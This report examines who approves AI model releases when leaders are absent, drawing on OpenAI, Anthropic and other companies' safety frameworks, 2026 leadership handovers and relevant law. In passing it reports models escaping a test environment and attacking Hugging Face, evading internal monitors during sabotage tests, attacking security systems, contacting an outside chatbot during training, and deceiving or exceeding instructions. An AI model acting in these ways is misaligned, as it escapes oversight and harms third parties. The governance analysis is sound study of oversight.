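# Oversight of deputies' decisions when senior leaders are absent or incapacitated, with application to AI release decisions

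## Who decides on an AI release, and what changes when that person is away

Companies that build advanced AI models must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. One senior executive often makes the final decision. When that executive is ill, on leave, on a long flight or has lost interest in that part of the job, somebody else has to decide. Oversight of deputies' decisions covers how an organisation picks that substitute, limits what the substitute may decide and checks the results. Governments, shipping lines and hospitals have needed such arrangements for much longer than AI companies, and they supply most of the evidence about what works because AI companies publish little about who decided what while a colleague was away.

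In this report, the leader is the person whose policy governs a decision and who normally makes it (economists say "principal"). A deputy decides in the leader's place during an absence, which is any period when the leader cannot or does not decide. A chief executive who is at work every day can therefore still be absent from a particular kind of decision. A release decision is a decision to give people inside or outside the company access to an AI model or to a riskier way of using one. The main worry is drift, the gap between what deputies decide and what the leader's policy, properly applied, would have required.

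### From test results to approval

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case study because the company published something at almost every step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for the release. It covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards (technical and organisational measures that keep its risks acceptable) before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if no release is planned.

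OpenAI staff first run automated evaluations and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that human experts must investigate further.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

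The firm finding came on September 1. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with suitable tools it could discover previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. The evidence was strong but not entirely consistent. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser that lacked some of its production protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran its own tests and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Under the framework, such a finding rests on "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Two careful people could have judged this evidence differently,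 which is one reason it matters who makes the judgment.

Staff then write a Safeguards Report for review. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

For Astra, this stage overlapped with a wider slowdown at OpenAI. In July, during a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on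 hold. It restarted that run on August 28.

The safeguards evidence was also mixed. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Whoever approved the release had to knowingly accept that weakness.

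Approval belongs to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person receives the advisory group's recommendation, accepts or refuses the remaining risk, and decides whether to release. The group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. The board of directors, which ranks above the chief executive, can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions.

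OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The system card records that the internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and then leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient, but that passage names no individual. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* identifies the officials who explained the decision to reporters on September 1. They were Amelia Glaese, the vice president over safety work, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety, and neither holds the position with final authority over the decision.

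OpenAI made its consequential choices about Astra over four weeks. It paused work on August 7, kept the largest run on hold, restarted it on August 28, and by September 1 had written that the safeguards were good enough for release. A deputy might have faced any one of these choices without the others. A leader who was away only on September 3 would have missed the announcement but not the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its framework while Astra was still under review, so a deputy who took over that week would have inherited a written policy that the company itself considered due for replacement.

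In late September OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Jain said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agreed with the outcome but argued that a private company should not make the decision. If governments took up that argument, releases would also need an outside approver, and someone would have to cover that approver's absences too.

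OpenAI later set out three stages of release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026): research in sealed environments, use by employees, and use by outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A leader can therefore be absent for an internal release decision that nobody outside the company will hear about.

### Releases that can be withdrawn and releases that cannot

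Most people use OpenAI's models through the company's own servers, so the models stay under its control and it can narrow or end access at any time. OpenAI used this control heavily when it released Astra, giving a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity features first, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders. Monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway through. If a deputy approves a release of this kind by mistake, the leader can undo it on returning.

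Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor them itself. OpenAI's framework treats publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new review, even if the model passed one when it was first released through the company's servers. Testers are also supposed to account for what outsiders could do by retraining the model.

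Shutting off a server-based model prevents further misuse but doesn't undo all the harm from releasing it. An attacker who has already used the model to write a working exploit keeps the exploit. A model can also do damage before any release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. When designing deputies' powers, it is therefore useful to ask how much of the harm from wrongly approving a release would remain after the leader returned and reversed the decision. Nearly all of it would remain if the weights had been published. After a limited trial on the company's own servers, very little might remain, depending on what the testers did in the meantime.

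Wrongly holding back a model also does harm, but that mistake is easier to recover from than wrongly releasing one. The company can still release the model a week later, although customers and defenders go without it for that week.

### Four kinds of absence

Planned leave is the easiest kind to prepare for. The leader knows when it will start, so they can choose a deputy, explain the pending decisions, and perhaps make some of them early. Nobody reliably knows when it will end, especially if it is medical leave.

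A leader may be unreachable for a few hours or a day or two because of a flight, a minor operation or a phone with no signal. The leader is still able to decide and will be back soon. A release can usually wait that long, but stopping something dangerous often can't. OpenAI's monitoring rules have reflected this since August 2026. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The published description doesn't require anyone to reach a senior executive first.

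An incapacitated leader cannot decide and may be unable to say so. A sedated leader cannot hand over authority, and a seriously confused one may insist that no handover is necessary, so someone else has to establish the incapacity. This makes incapacity a different problem from a long flight, even if both last a single day, because a colleague who wrongly declares a leader incapacitated takes power from someone who was fit to use it.

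When a leader withdraws gradually, it is hard to say when the absence began. The leader keeps the title, answers messages and attends meetings, but stops taking certain decisions, and a colleague starts taking them. Each step can look like a sensible division of labour, and often is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took one such step openly in March 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays reporting by The Information, Altman told staff that he would no longer directly oversee the safety and security teams and would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over security. Altman's final say over releases under the 2025 framework did not depend on that reporting line, but the change moved him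 further from the people who produce the evidence for those decisions. Announcing it at least let others see the change, which is harder when a leader withdraws without saying so.

### Acting leaders, delegates and successors

A deputy can either become acting leader, temporarily holding the whole office and all its powers, or receive delegated powers while the leader keeps the office. Delegation covers only the powers the leader lists, which may be just the power to approve one model's release.

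An acting leader can have much broader powers than a delegate. At OpenAI, Leadership appoints the members and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, so an acting chief executive could approve a release and also replace the people whose advice on it they disliked. A delegate whose letter of authority is explicitly limited to that release could approve it but not replace anyone. But a delegate with a short list of powers may need one that is not on it, and then someone must either reach the leader or leave the matter alone, a problem acting leaders rarely have.

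During a temporary absence, the leader's policy remains the standard, and colleagues can fairly ask whether a deputy's decision matched it. A permanent successor, however, is entitled to set a new policy. For example, a decision to release with weaker monitoring than the old leader would have accepted might be drift before the successor's appointment takes effect but a legitimate change afterward. People therefore need to know when the appointment takes effect, but in practice the date is often unclear because the deputy filling in frequently gets the job.

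### Two handovers in 2026

Fidji Simo was OpenAI's CEO of AGI Deployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) On April 3, 2026, she announced "several weeks" of medical leave in a memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). According to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* (2026), the company had more or less split in two, with Simo running much of the core business while Altman handled research and computing power.

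No single person took over all of it. Brockman took product, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, took other parts. In the terms above, this looks like delegation in pieces, with no acting leader. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that at the same time the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was moving to special projects and the chief marketing officer was stepping down to recover from cancer.

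Simo's leave, expected to last several weeks, lasted nearly fourteen. On July 9 she gave up the full-time role and became a part-time adviser. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026) quotes her statement explaining that recovery would take much longer than she had expected. Maxwell Zeff reported that week that Brockman kept the product teams he had been running and added go-to-market strategy. The temporary deputy for product thus became the permanent successor without a break.

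Public information suggests that safety decisions did not go through Simo. Before her leave began, the March changes had put safety under Chen and security under Brockman, and Altman or someone he designated gave final approval for releases. Hinchliffe's list of the duties that colleagues took over includes no safety approvals. If the March arrangement still held in April, Brockman was responsible for both security and product, which can conflict when a launch is close. No public account shows that they did, or that the leave led to a bad decision.

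OpenAI's safety reporting lines changed again that summer. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relayed a July report that the safety teams would answer to Glaese. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and said its leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Jain. Anyone standing in for the final approver during the Astra review would have received advice through reporting lines that were only weeks old.

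In the second case, which did not begin with a memo, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, on August 5, 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cited two unnamed people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said the departure had been at least a year in the making. Hassabis had been handing daily management of the Gemini models and consumer AI strategy to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect. Both sources said that nobody had pushed Hassabis out.

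The formal change altered the role as well as who held it. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini development as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. At least on paper, Pichai is now one step closer to decisions on which Hassabis previously had the final say.

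Neither Albergotti nor Nolan reports who approved Gemini releases during the year of transition, or who held authority over safety before or after August 5. Hassabis may have kept every safety decision while giving up the product ones; Albergotti lists preventing catastrophic harm from AI among the things Hassabis still cares about most. Neither account suggests that the handover led to a poor decision. But the only firm date is the last one, August 5, so a reviewer would have to ask inside the company to learn whose policy governed a particular Gemini release in the months before it.

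## What AI companies' rules and the law say about an absent decision-maker

OpenAI's published safety framework lets its chief executive name a substitute for release decisions. The company publishes no special limits on that person, so one deputy can hold a great deal of power. Anthropic's framework requires approval from two officers and names no substitute for either, so if one is absent, there may be nobody able to make the decision.

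Anthropic uses a few terms of its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. A marginal-risk argument is the claim that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger.

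| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the final decision | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, when they approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it |
| Stand-in | Whoever the chief executive designates | None named for either officer |
| Limits on the stand-in | None beyond those on the chief executive | None, because there is no stand-in |
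| What the board hears | Its safety committee has a view of the process and can demand reports | The two officers promptly send the board and the Trust their decision and the report |
| Who can reverse a decision | The board | No clause on reversal, but the board and the Trust must approve first if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
| Who can change the policy | The chief executive or the designee, after advice | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

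### OpenAI's designated person

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework defines OpenAI's Leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them". OpenAI has published no other rule on substitutes. It does not require the chief executive to put the designation in writing, give it an end date or choose someone of a particular rank. Nobody has to tell the board or the Safety Advisory Group about the designation. The chief executive could designate the head of the product team that wants to launch, or the chair of the advisory group, who would then rule on the group's own recommendation.

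The definition has wide effects because OpenAI gives Leadership other powers too. Taken literally, a designee is Leadership and could replace members of the advisory group, as an acting chief executive could. Members serve one-year terms, so a designee might only have to decline to reappoint them. Replacing the chair would matter most, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

The phrase is more naturally read broadly, because it defines who Leadership is wherever the word appears. An employee whom a designee told to replace the advisory group's chair would find no published ground for refusing. A narrower reading is possible because the appendix lists only two responsibilities directly under the definition, making final decisions and providing resources for the framework. The power to appoint advisers appears in a separate passage about the group's membership. A chief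 executive could also limit a designation to one release, but OpenAI does not require this.

The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but Leadership makes the final decision through the ordinary process. A designee could therefore also approve changes to the rules that are supposed to constrain designees. This was a practical possibility in August 2026, when OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

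A designee could also relax safeguards in response to a competitor. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions apply to whoever decides, but the decision does not have to go to the board.

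Only the chief executive can designate a deputy. If the chief executive fell into a coma before naming anyone, nobody would have authority under the framework to approve or refuse a release. The board could use its ordinary powers to appoint an acting chief executive, who would presumably count as "the CEO" throughout the appendix. The framework itself lets the board reverse a decision or order a revised course, which is more useful for correcting a deputy's decision than for appointing a deputy.

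The board also has to find out about a decision before it can correct it. OpenAI lets the Safety and Security Committee see the process and ask for more information, but does not promise to send it each decision or to say when a deputy made one. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) described the board's power under the first version of the framework as a veto. A veto can stop a release beforehand, but the current power to reverse a decision might not be used until after the release, when it would be of little use if a deputy had published the model's weights.

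OpenAI's commitments on record-keeping have a similar gap. The company commits to documenting the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it also commits to publishing its reasons for deploying the model. It does not commit to recording who accepted the remaining risk, which a returning leader would want to know first. A single person can approve a release, although OpenAI's security practices call for more than one person to approve a change to critical infrastructure.

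### Urgent risks, drills and decisions the advisers take themselves

OpenAI has a fast-track process for when a risk of severe harm develops suddenly. The company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with Leadership on an immediate response. The chair has no express authority to act alone if Leadership does not answer.

Newer technical controls make reaching the chief executive less important when the right response is to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety document, describes a central system called Control Room that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room goes down, research with the most advanced models stops.

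People still have to decide when to use such controls. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Some of the delay may have been technical, but much of it could have come from uncertainty over who had the authority to stop the work, which a faster switch would not resolve.

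Drills can show whether staff know whom to call. OpenAI planned regular safety drills in the 2023 version of its framework, MediaNama reported. In the change log for the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it was deprioritising them in favour of continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably the better way to test a safeguard, but it would not reveal that the only person who may approve a release is unreachable and has not designated a deputy.

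The advisory group can make some decisions without Leadership. It approves the company's descriptions of how severe harm could occur. It also decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, which can determine whether a model gets a full review. When employees disagree about publishing a safety incident, the group decides whether to publish it, according to 日本時事新聞. This work can continue while the chief executive is away. OpenAI publishes no alternate for the group's chair either, so it is less clear what happens when the chair is away.

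OpenAI is vaguer about who decides when a model moves from research to use by employees. In its November document, OpenAI names no approver for that step and writes only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. A deputy could therefore decide on an internal release without clearly breaking any published rule about who should decide.

### A second OpenAI framework and an unfinished rewrite

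OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California and European Union law. Its section on responsibility names legal entities instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. For further detail on release decisions, the document refers back to Appendix B. It adds nothing about stand-ins and uses the word "absence" only in a remark about missing evidence.

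The newer document would still help a deputy in one respect, because in it OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. With this record, a deputy can check whether the leader's reasons still apply instead of guessing what the leader would have wanted. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

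OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company announced a rewrite in August but does not appear to have produced a successor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI believes the current text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company builds.

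In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Astra reached Critical before the update, and OpenAI set out the safeguards it required in the September 1 announcement. A deputy who took over in late August with only the framework in hand could reasonably have concluded that development had to stop. A deputy who was equally loyal to the leader's policy but had attended the previous month's meetings might have concluded otherwise because of what they learned there.

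### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and comments, and both must approve the report. Together they make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. The board and the Trust promptly receive the decision, the report and the comments.

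Requiring two approvals guards against one person's bad judgment or bad faith. In its recommendations for the most capable systems, Anthropic calls for controls on misuse by insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". A chief executive who needs the officer's agreement cannot approve a report alone.

Neither approver has a published alternate, and the policy does not use the words "delegate" or "designee". Anthropic promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, so it could hardly leave the post empty permanently. But it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and does not say who signs if the officer is ill for two weeks.

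Requiring two people to approve a decision makes such gaps more common. Suppose each approver is unavailable on one working day in ten, and their absences are unrelated. The chance that both are present is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so at least one will be missing on 19% of days. If either could approve alone, absences would block a decision on only 1% of days, but the company would lose the second opinion on all the others. Real absences are less evenly spread, since both people may be away over the same holiday or occupied by the same crisis.

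When one approver is missing, the company can wait, and for a new release that will often be the right choice. But some of Anthropic's deadlines still apply during an absence. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. A long absence could force a choice between missing a deadline and departing from the approval procedure. Missing a deadline slightly is not necessarily serious. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it once finished a set of evaluations three days late, and says the extra time produced better results.

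The remaining approver might instead sign alone. That would avoid delay, but one person would be making a decision meant for two, with nobody there to object. It would also give either approver a reason to schedule contentious decisions for when the other is on holiday.

A third possibility is that a substitute signs in the missing person's place. This keeps two signatures, but the value of the second depends on who chose the substitute. If the chief executive picks one of their direct reports to cover for the Responsible Scaling Officer, the substitute may find it hard to refuse to sign. The second signature is more likely to remain a real check if the officer picks the substitute in advance, or if the board does.

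Anthropic already uses this kind of safeguard elsewhere in the policy. Staff can report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic designed these alternatives for conflicts of interest, but an alternate approver would need the same independence.

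Some of the policy's other checks are much less vulnerable to an absence. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that too much is missing. The Trust can also request an outside review on its own initiative. A company can safely let one person trigger a precaution, because the worst result is usually an unnecessary review.

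### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every model, so it is not entirely clear who must approve a release between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. The chief executive's joint role covers the report and the plans that follow from it. A release that the last report did not anticipate might therefore require only the officer's approval under the written rules, although in practice the company may require the chief executive's as well.

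If Anthropic deploys a model internally between reports and no report would otherwise cover the decision, it must discuss in its next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. This is the closest either company comes to a published procedure for reviewing a deputy's decision. This review would work better if the report also had to record who made the decision and whether that person was standing in for someone else.

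The marginal-risk rule is the clearest case in which Anthropic moves a decision upward. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. A deputy under pressure to launch will find it appealing to argue that a competitor has released something just as dangerous. At Anthropic, that deputy would need the approval of two outside bodies to act on this argument, while at OpenAI a designee could approve the corresponding change. Boards also cope with absences better than individual officers do, since they can usually meet with a member missing.

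A deputy at either company also has to keep up with changes to the policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. An officer who left on April 1 and returned on June 1 would have missed three revisions, including one that gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic's board approves every revision, so a deputy could not have made those changes alone. Neither company limits how long a substitute may serve, although some governments set such limits for acting officials.

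### Councils, executives and risk owners at other companies

In its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft gave the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. This resembles OpenAI's clause, except that several executives can delegate the decision instead of one.

Under Amazon's framework of the same month, any finding that a model has crossed a critical threshold goes to three people: the senior vice president of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to launch. With three recipients, a warning is unlikely to be missed because one is absent, but if the chief security officer is the one absent, nobody whose main job is security receives it.

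Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous capability. A council can decide without one of its members, so nobody has to name a deputy for a short absence. But outsiders may find it harder to learn whose judgment determined the decision. For example, the public accounts of Demis Hassabis's gradual withdrawal do not show whether it changed how these councils worked.

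Meta's 2025 framework left release approval to a leadership team. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to assign a "risk owner" to each main area of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Naming an owner makes it clear who is responsible and makes it easy to notice when that person leaves and nobody is covering. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone copying an arrangement should check the current wording first.

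### What the law requires

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' own frameworks were one foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators adopted the idea that developers should publish their safety procedures, but were less prescriptive about who must make the decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company's internal governance practices ensure that it follows its procedures. The law does not require the company to name an individual who approves releases, or to arrange for someone to stand in when that individual is absent. OpenAI lists a legal entity as the responsible party, which is consistent with the law.

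The duty to comply could still matter when a deputy acts. If a company's published rule requires two particular officers to approve a release and a third person signs instead, the company may have broken its own framework and therefore the law. For OpenAI, this depends partly on whether Appendix B counts as part of the document it published for California, which refers to the appendix only for additional detail. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a departure from the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically breach SB 53.

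New York's legislature came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it did not cover who could approve a release when they were away. Later amendments made the Act more like California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). An auditor could ask who had approved each release and on what authority, and a company with no record of its designated deputies would have trouble answering. But the audit requirement does not by itself oblige a company to appoint a deputy.

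The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed of the four about responsibility. It is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter asks a signatory to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- Oversight of the whole process goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
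- Ownership of the risks goes to senior executives who run core activities such as research or products.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one senior executive who does not run those core activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the process works goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

This separation would rule out some bad choices of deputy. If the head of product covered for the chief risk officer, one person would both take the risks and monitor them, which the Code is meant to prevent. The Code also calls for signatories to give the responsible people adequate resources, and a company that left one of these posts empty for months would struggle to show that it had done so. Yet the chapter has no rule on absences, so a signatory can fill all four roles properly and still have nobody with authority to act when one of those people is in hospital.

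Reporting deadlines put more direct pressure on companies to arrange cover. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Neither period is long enough to wait for the responsible executive to return from an ordinary holiday, so whoever stands in needs the information to write the report and the authority to send it.

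### Rules that the companies do not publish

The companies may have filled many of these gaps privately. Large companies commonly keep internal schedules of who may approve what, and boards can pass resolutions that name an acting chief executive in advance. Companies have good reasons not to publish such documents, since a list of the people who can approve a release, in order of succession, would help anyone who wanted to pressure or impersonate them.

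Both companies acknowledge that they have material beyond what they publish. OpenAI calls its regulatory framework a public summary of the fuller safety document it maintains for the EU. OpenAI also has an incident response plan with procedures for rating an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. Anthropic updated its internal policy on reporting breaches in February 2026 but didn't post the new version until late March, so for some weeks staff followed rules that outsiders could not see. The lack of a published alternate decision-maker is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

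If Anthropic has an unpublished rule that lets someone sign for the Responsible Scaling Officer, either that person temporarily counts as the officer or the company is departing from its published procedure. Employees can challenge an improper approval only if they know who was allowed to give it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the reviewer could ask to see any such rule. At OpenAI, four outside assessors began work under agreements signed in November, but Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as focusing their first assessments on alignment and safeguards, not on who has authority to approve.

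A private rule is also little use if the people who need it have never read it. A director at either company could quickly check by asking the head of safety who would decide on a release tomorrow if the chief executive were unconscious, and then asking for the document that gives that person the power.

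## How a deputy's decisions move away from the leader's policy

A deputy with clear authority and good intentions can still depart from the leader's policy. In an invented case, a chief executive goes on leave for six weeks, and the head of product decides on releases in the meantime. The chief executive's policy is to widen access to a new model only as its safeguards are shown to work. When the chief executive returns, far more people have access than the policy allows, although nobody has knowingly broken a rule.

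### Preferences, knowledge, instructions and pressure

The head of product may want launches more than the leader does. Someone who spends the year preparing releases deals with the effects of delay every day, and can weigh the same evidence honestly and still favour release slightly more than the leader would. A head of security might lean the other way. Such a preference shifts decisions in the same direction, so it is easier to see in a series of decisions than in a single one. One early launch is weak evidence of a difference, but a deputy who resolves nine out of ten close calls in favour of launching probably wants something different from the leader.

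Political scientists call a version of this problem "bureaucratic drift". Legislators pass a law, an agency carries it out, and the agency's decisions move toward what its own officials prefer. This can happen openly if the people who could overrule the officials disagree with each other. Suppose policy runs from 0 (strict) to 10 (permissive) and the law sets it at 4. Two legislative chambers, one preferring 3 and the other 6, must both agree to any change. An agency that prefers 8 can move policy to 6 and keep it there, because the more permissive chamber will refuse to move it back. If the agency moved policy to 7, both chambers would want something stricter and could agree on it. A deputy has similar freedom if reversing a release requires the agreement of two people with different views on risk.

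A deputy who shares the leader's goals may still know less than the leader. The leader may remember that a certain test gave falsely reassuring results last year, or may have promised a government agency two weeks' notice of any launch. Mistakes from missing information can favour either launching or waiting, so a reviewer who looks only for bias will overlook them. The deputy also knows things the leader doesn't, such as this morning's test results. A reviewer should therefore measure drift against the leader's policy as applied to the current facts, rather than against what the leader would have guessed from last month's figures.

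Instructions rarely cover everything. A deputy told to go ahead "if the tests look fine" has to decide whether one failure in forty is fine. The deputy can use their own preference or guess the leader's, and if nobody corrects the guess, it becomes the precedent for the next decision. No company can remove all the vagueness from its policy, and even OpenAI's detailed framework left room for judgment about Astra.

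Colleagues can also use the leader's absence to reopen an argument they have lost. A team whose launch the leader refused in May can propose it again in June to a deputy who may not know about the refusal. A deputy who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to keep those colleagues happy. Customers, investors and a competitor's launch can add to the pressure. There is very little public evidence on how often this happens inside AI companies. Sometimes the colleagues will have a good case, so the deputy has to work out whether their argument is better than the one the leader rejected.

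### What a difference in preferences costs

Economists have studied differences in preferences most closely. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in 1977. A leader hands a decision to someone who is better informed but wants something slightly different. The leader can't use bonuses to correct the difference and can only restrict the options that person may choose from.

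To apply the idea to a release, let 0 mean no outside access to an AI model and 1 mean the widest access the company would ever consider right. The right degree of openness, θ, depends on facts that the deputy will learn and the leader won't. When the leader leaves, θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The leader wants the deputy to choose θ, but the deputy wants θ + b, where b is the extra openness the deputy prefers. The leader's loss is the square of the difference between the deputy's choice and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

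With full discretion, the deputy always overshoots by b, and the leader's loss is b².

The leader could instead impose a freeze, telling the deputy to choose 0.5 whatever the facts are. This is the same as a hold only if access is already at 0.5. Choosing 0.5 is right on average but can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. The average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

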